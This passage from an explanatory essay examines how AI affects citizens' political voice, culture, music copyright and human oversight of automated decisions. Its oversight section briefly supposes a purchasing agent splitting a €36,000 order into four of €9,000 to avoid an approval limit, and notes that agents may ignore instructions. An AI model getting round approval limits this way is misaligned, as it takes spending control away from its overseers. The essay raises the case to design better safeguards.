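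Huq's exception for ethical judgement therefore covers many government decisions. A sensible law would require an agency to test a system before using it, and would give people a human hearing when they bring facts the system lacks, plead hardship or challenge the rule. Human approval of the thousands of ordinary cases would matter less.

### Consultation and shared power

Appeals deal with decisions about one person. To affect the rules, citizens need a political voice. Governments offer many forms of participation that do not require officials to act on what citizens say. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result.

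| Arnstein's rungs | Citizens' position | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and therapy | Officials try to change the citizens | A chatbot persuades residents to like the reservoir |
| Informing, consultation and placation | Citizens may hear and speak, but officials decide | A model summarises residents' objections for the council |
| Partnership, delegated power and citizen control | Citizens share the decision or make it | Residents use a model to study the plan, then vote on whether to allow it |

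Arnstein called the middle group of rungs on her ladder "tokenism". The ladder measures only power, so the top rung is not always the best. Residents with complete control over their valley might refuse every new house and leave outsiders with nowhere to live. But the ladder is useful for judging AI projects, because a tool can make consultation much faster and more pleasant without giving anyone more power.

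### AI as a mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to select a statement, then revised it after the members criticised it.

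The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. The human mediators were other participants, though, and skilled facilitators might have done better. Group members never talked to one another, and no public body had promised to act on what they wrote, so the process counts as consultation at most on Arnstein's ladder.

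Later projects have been larger but less controlled. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky proposed about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised the results. The same year, a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then checked the results.

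These projects show that AI can handle more contributions than officials could read, but not that the contributions changed any policy, and the Bowling Green project had no comparison group. Sorting responses into themes is also a form of control over the agenda. If only one resident knows that an old mine lies under the proposed reservoir, a summary of the most common themes may leave out her comment. A council can reduce this risk by asking the tool to list unusual factual claims separately.

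### Delegates and mass comments

Few citizens have time to follow every decision that affects them, and an AI delegate could do it for them. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that each citizen train a software agent to predict how she would vote on legislation. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested a related idea in 2024 by interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and building an AI agent from each interview. The agents matched people's answers to a social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

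That is impressive, but an election result also depends on which way the errors fall. Suppose 52% of citizens favour a proposal and a tenth of delegates misjudge their owners. If the errors are equally common on both sides, the delegates still approve the proposal with 51.6%. If a tenth of supporters' delegates err and no opponents' delegates do, support falls to 46.8% and the proposal fails. Delegates built on the same model could easily share such a bias. They would also predict what a citizen thinks now, but she might change her mind after hearing from a neighbour who will lose his farm.

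An AI delegate is safer if it warns a resident that the council will discuss a reservoir plan on Tuesday, explains the plan and drafts her objection, but lets her decide whether to send it. But if everyone uses a delegate this way, officials will receive far more text, and some of it won't come from real people. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Those campaigns used cruder methods than those available today. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, had a language model write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people could not distinguish them from genuine ones.

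Legislators may not notice when a language model has written the emails they receive. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by a language model, and the response rates differed by less than two percentage points. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment survey of Californians, only 8% were very confident that they could tell real from fake content online.

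An official can judge the information in a comment by whether it's true, whoever wrote it. But she can no longer count emails to find out how many people object. She could instead verify each sender's identity, which might deter people who fear their employer or landlord, or survey a random sample of residents. The sample is harder to flood and includes people who would never have written in.

### AI that drafts rules or holds office

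AI already writes some law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to draft and review legislation, and ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The danger is that no legislator voting on a text will know what it leaves out. AI drafting alone takes no power from voters, because legislators have always voted on texts written by staff and lobbyists.

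From 1989, residents' assemblies in Porto Alegre helped decide how the city spent its investment budget. The assemblies, which did not need computers, were an example of shared power in Arnstein's sense.

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a government title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, previously a virtual assistant on the government's services website, as a minister for public procurement that could not be bribed. The opposition called this unconstitutional. The decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so a human politician still held the legal power.

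This is nearly the reverse of the caseworker's position. She signs decisions that software has made, whereas decisions issued in Diella's name may be made by the people who choose its instructions, data and supplier. Using software that cannot be corrupted would do little good if the person who writes the tender still can be. To find out how much influence the system has, auditors would need to compare which bidders win contracts with and without its advice. Bidders would also need a named official to question and a court that could overturn an award.

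Turnout and the number of comments are poor indicators of political voice, since both could rise while people's influence fell. A council could instead publish its preferred option before each consultation and survey a random sample of residents after they had studied it. Anyone could then count how often the council changed course when most of those surveyed opposed its preference. A falling rate over several years would be a sign that residents were losing influence, especially if the council was holding more consultations.

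## Taking part in culture: making, selecting and passing on

What residents want for their valley depends partly on the stories they know about it, the songs they sing and what their teachers told them. Kulveit and colleagues count all of this as culture. People take part in it by making works, selecting which ones spread, and learning them and passing them on. Nearly everyone selects works and passes them on, though most people never compose any. For example, a fiddler writes a tune, a dance band picks it for Saturday nights, and a pupil learns it by ear and later teaches it to her son with a slightly different ending.

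AI systems can now do some of the making, selecting and passing on of culture. One system writes songs, another chooses what a listener hears next, and a chatbot teaches a child the chords. A person can lose influence as a maker and gain it as a selector. For example, a musician who generates twenty songs with AI and releases one makes less of her music than she once did, but she has far more versions to choose from.

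### Customs and their carriers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory of cultural evolution when they claim that the harm a custom could do was limited. A custom had to leave its community able to compete with others, and it had to appeal to individuals by being useful, moving them or exploiting some weakness.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this limit works. Suppose each follower of an extreme fasting diet converts 0.3 new people a year, and a tenth of followers give it up each year. If the diet also makes a share m of followers too ill to continue each year, it spreads only if 0.3 > 0.1 + m, so it dies out if it disables more than 20% of its followers a year. Now suppose automated accounts recruit another 1,000 people a year, however ill the earlier followers are. Even if the diet disables half its followers every year, the number of followers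 settles at 1,000 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3), or about 3,300, and stays there as long as the accounts keep posting.

AI systems that select and summarise works could also change which ones succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect these systems to favour works that AI can easily understand and transmit. A 2025 experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues, including Kulveit, provides some support for this. They had language models choose between products, research papers and films based on short descriptions. The models tended to choose items with descriptions written by a language model, and people showed this preference less strongly.

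Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and defensive persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

AI may also speed up cultural change. People gradually learned to recognise spam and crude propaganda. If a system can test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory in a day and keep the most gripping ones, people have less time to learn to resist them.

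Much of this is speculative. The old limit was weak, since foot-binding lasted for centuries in China and ended partly because reformers campaigned against it. Researchers disagree about how far competition between communities shaped culture. Print and broadcasting had already let messages reach people without a chain of carriers, and a dangerous book can outlive everyone who acted on it. Somebody also has to pay for the computers that run the automated accounts in the model, so some human still influences those accounts, though it may not be anyone they recruit. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, and companies then adjusted their models to suppress it. The argument about speed is stronger because it doesn't depend on why past communities failed.

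### How much makes someone an author

Copyright law has to distinguish making a work from ordering or choosing one. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on where this line falls when people use AI. A person is the author only of expression she controls, such as a particular melody, and not of an idea, such as that of a sad song. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

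The US Copyright Office gave the example of a prompt for a picture of a cat. The generator followed the prompt but also supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added an out-of-place human hand, according to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

People who do more than write prompts can own part of the result. Sookman's *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (2025) explains that copyright can cover a person's own material if it remains perceptible in the output. It can also cover the creative ways she selects, arranges or modifies that output. A musician who hums her own melody into a generator could therefore keep her rights in that melody. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* notes that an author who uses AI merely as an aid does not lose her copyright.

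The best-known court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture with no claimed human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as its creator, the US Copyright Office refused to register it, and two courts upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. It could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that the courts did not decide how much human input is enough for copyright.

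Jason Allen's case raises that question directly. He used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney, an image generator, to make a picture that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Brooks (2026), in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, reports the Office's position that effort and repetition do not replace human creation, although Allen could have registered the edits he made afterwards. He compares Midjourney to a camera. The case was still pending in late November 2026, with both sides asking the court for summary judgment, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

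The Office compares prompting to throwing dice, which is fair if each new prompt produces a fresh song. The musician may make hundreds of choices over a week, but only her last prompt and last choice then directly shape what she releases. Choosing one song out of twenty settles about as much as answering four yes-or-no questions (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3), while the generator determines thousands of such details of melody, harmony and timing. If the generator instead keeps the verse she liked and changes only the chorus, her choices accumulate, and she may end up determining much of the song. Because the Office limited its conclusion to the technology of early 2025, better controls could change the answer.

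Some Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in work made with AI. In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court held that a user was the author of an AI-generated image because he had chosen the model, written the prompts, set the parameters and made the final selection, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*. In September 2026 a Wuhan court protected a 47-episode drama whose pictures and voices came mainly from AI. The court examined the whole production process, in which the company's staff had planned the script, designed the prompts, discarded clips that didn't fit and edited the rest, according to National Law Review's *Wuhan Court Considers AI Token Costs in Calculating Damages for Copyright Infringement*.

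However, a Shanghai court refused to protect six sets of prompts, which it considered unordered lists of common artistic terms, National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) reports. CNA's *China’s courts grapple with copyright issues in the age of AI-generated art* reports that courts now expect more human creativity as the tools become easier to use. The Supreme People's Court left the issue out of its national rules on AI disputes in September 2026 because opinions differed too widely, according to Li Jian, one of its senior judges.

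| What the musician does | United States | China, judging by lower-court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one prompt and releases the first song | No copyright in the generated song | Probably none, because she made few choices |
| Revises prompts for a week and releases one song | None in the Copyright Office's view, but Allen's case is pending | Possibly, if she can show how her choices shaped the song |
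| Arranges and edits generated parts by hand | Copyright in her arrangement and edits, if they are creative enough | Probably copyright in the finished song |

These cases concern pictures and video, so courts might treat songs differently. Enforcement also depends heavily on applicants' honesty. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* describes a comic book that the Copyright Office registered before learning that its images came from AI. The Office then replaced the registration with one covering only the story and layout. The musician could register a song she generated with a single prompt as her own, and perhaps nobody would find out.

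If people mostly obey the rule, it gives companies a reason to involve human makers. A film studio that cannot own a fully generated script needs a writer whose contribution it can own. But the studio might need only a little of her work, and companies that make money from a constant supply of new material may not care whether they own it.

### Uploads, listening and reading

Deezer, a French music streaming service, uses its own software to detect tracks from generators such as Suno and Udio. In June 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which made up more than half of new music on peak days, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. If these tracks average three minutes, playing one day's worth of them back to back would take more than six months.

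Hardly anyone listens to most AI tracks. Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that they account for 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because bots played the tracks to generate royalties. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine plays of AI music make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. A North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new*.

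AI tracks make up a much larger share of uploads than of listening because uploading another track costs almost nothing, while people have limited hours to listen and can choose from decades of older recordings. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The low share of listening therefore partly reflects this policy, and we can't tell from it what listeners would choose otherwise. A service could find out by recommending AI tracks to a random group of users and comparing what they then play with what other users play.

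Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer and found that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, contrasts this with the playlists of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% of whom had at least one such track. The two figures come from different groups of people, and a single track was enough to put someone in the 57%.

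The 57% figure is also very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose a new subscriber has 500 songs, all made by people. If the software wrongly flags one song in 1,000, it has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of hers. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance is 5%. An error rate that hardly affects the count of daily uploads could therefore greatly inflate the share of people with AI music.

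People are poor at telling AI music from human music by ear. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, random guessing would give a pass rate of about 12%. The actual rate was 3%, perhaps because people tend to assume that music is made by humans.

Studies of written text show a similar gap between production and attention. In 2025 Graphite, a search marketing firm, analysed 65,000 English-language web articles with detection software and classified about half of the recent ones as mainly AI-written. Graphite tested the software too. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. The observed share can be corrected for these errors:

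true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

This lowers 50% to about 48%. Among articles that appeared in Google's search results, the software classified only 14% as AI-written, or about 10% after the same correction. The true error rates may be higher, because newer models and human editing can make AI text harder to detect.

The definition of AI text matters even more. Ahrefs, another search marketing company, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. Most pages mixed human and AI text, and it isn't possible to tell from the percentages whether the person wrote the argument or only corrected the punctuation.

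None of these figures measures how much people influence what is selected. A listener might hear only human musicians while a recommendation system chooses every song. To measure her influence, a service would need to record how often she searches for music herself and how much its recommendations change when she asks for something different.

### Sameness

AI can make individual works better while making them more alike. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Other people rated the stories written with up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel than those written without AI, and less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another more.

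Using different companies' models may not solve this. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. The same year, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to people and models, and found that different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's did. A listener with a choice of ten generators could therefore have less choice than she thinks.

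These experiments mostly used simple prompts. Someone who asks for an unusual metaphor, rejects the river metaphor and supplies details from her own life can get more varied results. Readers may also tire of familiar phrases and prefer writers who avoid them. People also repeated each other before AI, and thousands of pop songs, for example, share the same four chords.

AI phrasing has begun to appear in human speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading AI-written scripts aloud, so in 2025 Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek looked at unscripted podcasts about science and technology. They found that many of these words had become more common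 there too, but not all. Some of the words were probably becoming more common anyway. A person can also pick up a word from a chatbot without adopting the opinions it expresses.

Changes in vocabulary are easier to measure than changes in what people learn and pass on. The fiddle tune gained a new ending because a pupil misremembered it or preferred her own. If a million pupils learn the tune from one model, they may all learn the same ending. But a curious pupil could ask the model for six regional versions that no teacher in her town knows. She can pass on more if she learns to play them than if she only asks for recordings, because she could still teach her son if the service closed.

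### Labels, certificates and contracts

Labels would help people choose music knowing whether AI was used to make it, and 80% of respondents to Deezer's 2026 survey want them on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. The recording industry bodies RIAA and IFPI are campaigning for two labels, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", which artists, record labels and distributors would apply voluntarily. But voluntary labels will probably miss many of the tracks that listeners most want to know about, because musicians have reasons not to disclose their use of AI. Wendel reports that 54% of people consider it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement. The Decoder cites a Rolling Stone investigation in which leading producers kept their use of AI generators secret because they feared a backlash.

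The "AI-assisted" label is also too broad. It could cover both a singer who used software to remove background noise and one who generated everything except her voice. If most new songs eventually carry it, listeners will learn little from it. A short credit stating who wrote the melody and lyrics and who performed them would be more useful.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception is sensible for a newspaper whose editor checks the facts, but it would also tempt a publisher to have an editor approve sixty articles in an afternoon with little checking.

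A certificate can instead identify work that people made. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books, which allows minor uses of AI such as checking spelling. Authors have an incentive to claim this mark, unlike an AI label, but so do dishonest authors, and the scheme relies largely on their word. Drafts and recording sessions would be better evidence, like the production process that the Wuhan court examined, but a studio can collect them more easily than a teenager with a phone can, and AI could forge them.

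Music platforms can act faster than legislators. The music store Bandcamp bans AI-generated music, and TIDAL announced in June 2026 that it would stop fully AI-generated tracks from earning royalties. Deezer plans to remove AI tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. By the end of 2026, it also intends to let users exclude AI music from their searches. An optional filter suits a divided public, since 41% of streaming users want to filter out AI music and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

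These rules also give platforms more power over musicians. If a service received 90,000 human-made tracks a day and its software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 as AI-made, 90 tracks a day could lose recommendations or royalties. The musicians would need to be told and be able to send their recordings to a reviewer who can reverse the decision. Platforms should also publish their error rates for different kinds of music, because software might mistake unfamiliar or heavily electronic styles for AI music more often.

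Award organisers have an easier task because they judge few works and can ask detailed questions. Since 2023, the Grammy Awards have required human authorship to be "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial). The rule lets musicians use AI but excludes songs that people barely shaped, though "meaningful" is no easier to define here than for decisions in a benefits office. Awards also affect few of the songs people hear each day.

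Union contracts give makers more direct power. The agreement that ended the 2023 American screenwriters' strike barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. A studio that generated a script with AI and hired a writer to fix it couldn't use the AI draft to reduce her credit or pay her only for a rewrite. The actors' agreement of the same year required studios to get consent and pay for digital copies of performers. Studios also had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a synthetic performer in place of a human one.

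The writers' contract ran until May 2026 and the actors' until June 2026. Unions have to defend such terms at every renewal, when AI may be able to do more of their members' work. The terms also bind only the companies that sign them. A songwriter who works alone has no studio to strike against, and neither agreement stops audiences from choosing AI films made elsewhere.

### Wider access to making

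AI also lets many people make things they could not have made before. A man who has lost the use of his hands can produce the song he hears in his head, and a village choir can get an arrangement for the four voices it has. In 1982 a London branch of the Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesisers, which musicians now treat as ordinary instruments. Opinion varies widely on whether AI will also become an ordinary instrument. In Deezer's survey, 61% of Brazilians thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries surveyed.

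This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban the tools or treat every AI-assisted song as fake, but a weaker reply to the worry about influence, because making a song doesn't give a person listeners. If the number of songs doubles and total listening time stays the same, the average song gets half as much listening. New musicians then depend even more on whoever controls the recommendations. That matters to someone who wants a career or to change how people think, but not to a grandfather who sings his song to his family.

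How much a person contributes also depends on the tool. A generator that turns one sentence into a finished song helps people own a recording more than it helps them compose. If it let a musician hum a melody, keep the second verse and change a single chord, she would have more control over her song and, in the United States, a better claim to its copyright.

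## Keeping people in decisive roles

Labels and AI delegates can keep people informed, but they don't give anyone the power to decide. A musician who wants more control over her songs can switch to a better music generator, but a caseworker can't shorten her own queue, and a clerk whose valley may become a reservoir can't give herself a vote on the plan. Someone else has to design the caseworker's and clerk's roles.

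### What makes a role decisive

A decisive role is one whose holder can stop, change or reverse an outcome and is able to judge when to do so. She needs:

- power to change the outcome, whether that is one claim or the rule behind thousands of claims
- knowledge of the case, the system and the options it left out
- time to use that knowledge
- security, meaning that honest use of the power won't cost her her job, pay or liberty.

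These four requirements overlap with the elements courts look for in a human reviewer, but they apply equally to a director, a minister or a juror. A role stops being decisive if any one of them is missing. The head of personnel lacks knowledge of 390 applicants, and the caseworker lacks time on Friday. If each requirement held on 80% of days, independently of the others, all four would hold on only 41% of days.

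Security is the easiest to overlook. In 1670 a London court fined and jailed jurors who had refused to convict the Quaker William Penn. One of them, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment. The chief justice freed him, establishing that courts may not punish jurors for their verdict. Jurors already had the power to acquit, and the ruling let them use it safely. They can still be prosecuted for taking bribes. An office could similarly protect the caseworker's honest overrides while disciplining her for ignoring files.

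### Offices reserved for people

The simplest design is a rule that only humans may hold certain offices or make certain decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a doctor or another qualified health professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

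Such a rule guarantees that a person has power, but not that any of the other requirements are met. A president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide, and the warning may have come from software. A doctor can also sign a decision after barely reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

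Reserving an office for a human does the most good when the officeholder controls rules or can remove other officeholders. A minister who can suspend the benefits system, or a judge who can declare income averaging unlawful, can correct thousands of decisions at once. If the law reserved only the caseworker's signature, the department could comply while still giving her sixty claims to sign in a day, too many to review properly.

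### Approval at selected points

In January 2026 Singapore launched guidance for companies that use AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the guidance the first of its kind. The guidance recommends human approval at significant checkpoints instead of at every step. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), includes checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare, for irreversible actions, such as payments or permanent deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount.

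The software firm Dayos, one of the companies in the framework, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show that the sorting works.

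IMDA also suggests that companies require written reasons for high-risk actions whether the reviewer approves or rejects them, which would remove the caseworker's incentive to approve. But it also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, as a possible sign of compromised oversight, and this could restore the incentive. If everyone else in the office approves everything, a caseworker who reads the files and rejects some actions will be the outlier. The office should check whether her overrides were right before it questions her.

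### Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

A made-up example shows what selective review saves. Suppose a benefits department makes 10,000 decisions a day.

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Minutes each | Hours a day | Eight-hour reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | about 42 |
| Review the most consequential 1% | 100 | 30 | 50 | about 6 |

The department needs about a seventh of the staff. Each reviewer gets fifteen times as long per file, so she could phone the claimant about the insurance payment.

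Whether this catches more errors depends on which 100 files she and her colleagues see. Suppose the 10,000 decisions include 100 serious errors. If reviewers with two minutes catch 20% of them, they correct 20. If reviewers with thirty minutes catch 80% of the errors in the files they see, they need 25 errors among their 100 files to do as well. A random 100 files would contain one on average, so the selection has to be at least 25 times better than chance.

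### Who picks the 1%

If the AI system chooses which files people review, it has the agenda control that RAND warns about. For example, a model that classifies insurance payments as income with high confidence will not flag the affected files as doubtful.

Legislators or managers could instead write a rule, such as requiring a person to review every decision to stop a family's income. Others can read and dispute the rule, but an agent may get around it. If the tool manufacturer's purchasing agent needs approval for orders above €10,000, it could split a €36,000 order into four of €9,000. The limit therefore has to apply to the total ordered from each supplier.

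Claimants could also select cases for review by requesting one of their own. They often have information the system lacks, but many people who have been wronged never complain. Random sampling also covers people who don't complain, although it finds few errors.

A sensible department would combine these methods. It might fill 60 of the 100 places by rule, 20 at claimants' request and 20 at random. Over 20 working days, the random places would cover 400 files. If 1% of all decisions contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in that sample would be less than 2%, provided the reviewers recognised the errors they saw. The department would soon learn whether its rule was selecting the wrong files. Someone independent of the system's supplier should draw the random sample.

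### Goals and limits in advance

People can also control an agent before it starts work, by setting its goals, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop. An opinion article in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no recommends moving from continual approval to this kind of mandate, and requiring organisations to document that they have control rather than just that a person is present.

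IMDA advises companies to enforce limits through the software around an agent where they can, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction. The tool manufacturer could tell its agent never to spend more than €50,000 a week, but it would be safer to give the agent an account that blocks spending above that limit. The payments company Ant International is trying out a way for staff to write the limits themselves. Staff describe a task in plain language, revise the procedure the software proposes, and confirm it before the software turns it into code. A compliance officer who can't program can therefore read and change the procedure the agent will follow.

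This design suits legislatures and boards, which would not review individual cases anyway. It gives them little protection against problems they failed to foresee. Robodebt also followed rules that people had set in advance, and those in charge did not respond when the rules proved wrong. Someone therefore needs to hear about the effects of the limits and have the power to rewrite them. An expiry date on the agent's authority would help, because the authority would lapse unless the agent's owners looked at the results and renewed it.

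### Delegation that people can undo

Reversible delegation means that people can undo what an agent did and can also take the work back. Whether they can undo an action depends on timing. The managing director can cancel an order for steel until the supplier has cut the steel. A delay between an agent's decision and its effect gives her time to intervene but slows deliveries.

Taking the work back is harder. Suppose the benefits department has kept only six reviewers when its system starts making absurd decisions. Even if each reviewer could decide a claim from scratch in two minutes, together they would get through only 1,440 of the 10,000 that arrive each day. The minister has the power to switch the system off, but doing so would leave most claimants waiting, so she will probably hesitate.

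The department could keep the other 36 reviewers in different jobs and have each decide claims by hand one day a month. Together, this would take less than two full-time employees' working time. IMDA warns that agents often take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, and advises employers to identify each job's core skills and give people enough practice to maintain them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

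IMDA also recommends that systems block an agent's action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable. The department has to decide what should happen when each kind of action is blocked. If the agent tries to stop someone's benefit, the payment should continue. Blocking a new claimant's first payment could leave her without food, so she might need an emergency payment until a person is available.

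### Slowing down

All these designs take time to set up, and AI may change faster than an office can train people or a parliament can pass a law. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposes that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He mainly wants time for safety research, but also cites time for public deliberation as a benefit. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google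 DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that some AI developers want companies to stop releasing their newest models.

The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reports that Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. It also says that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

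A mandatory wait would give Anthropic's own researchers a more decisive role, because they could study a model before it helped to build the next one. It would do less for the benefits office, because six weeks is short compared with the EU's sixteen-month postponement of its oversight rules for recruitment and benefits. Companies could also develop models quickly but deploy them slowly. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Slow deployment would help the benefits office directly, since the office could test its reviewers on one version before the next arrived. But it would not restrict how companies use the models internally.

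### Why firms drop human roles

A firm that keeps people in decisive roles may lose business to one that doesn't. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a version of this problem in which dismissed workers spend less and every firm loses some sales. The numbers here are invented but follow the paper's formula. Two firms each earn 10 if both keep their staff. A firm that automates saves 3, but its former workers spend 4 less, so each firm loses 2. Each cell gives firm A's profit and then firm B's.

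| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| A automates | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

If firm B keeps its people, firm A earns 11 by automating and 10 by keeping its own. If B automates, A earns 9 by automating and 8 otherwise. A therefore earns more by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both automate and end up with 9 when they could have had 10. This happens even if both foresee the result. A single firm with no rivals would bear the whole loss of 4 to save 3, so it would keep its people.

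A promise to hold back does not change these payoffs, because each firm still gains 1 by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't easily see how far a firm has automated, and that punishing it later won't undo the change. A shared standard therefore needs inspection and a penalty greater than 1. Embedded evaluators could inspect AI companies.

The standard also needs enough members. Suppose ten firms share each loss of 4 equally, and some of them act as one to maximise their joint profit. They will hold back only if they bear more than 3 of the 4, so at least eight firms must join.

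A mandate to keep the roles leaves both firms with 10. A tax of 2 on automating has the same result, because A would earn 9 instead of 10 by automating alone, and 7 instead of 8 if B had automated too. The tax equals the loss that each firm imposes on the other by automating. Redistribution alone would not change the firms' choice in this model. Automating would still earn each firm more if a basic income raised every figure in the table by 5, or if a tax took a fifth of all profits.

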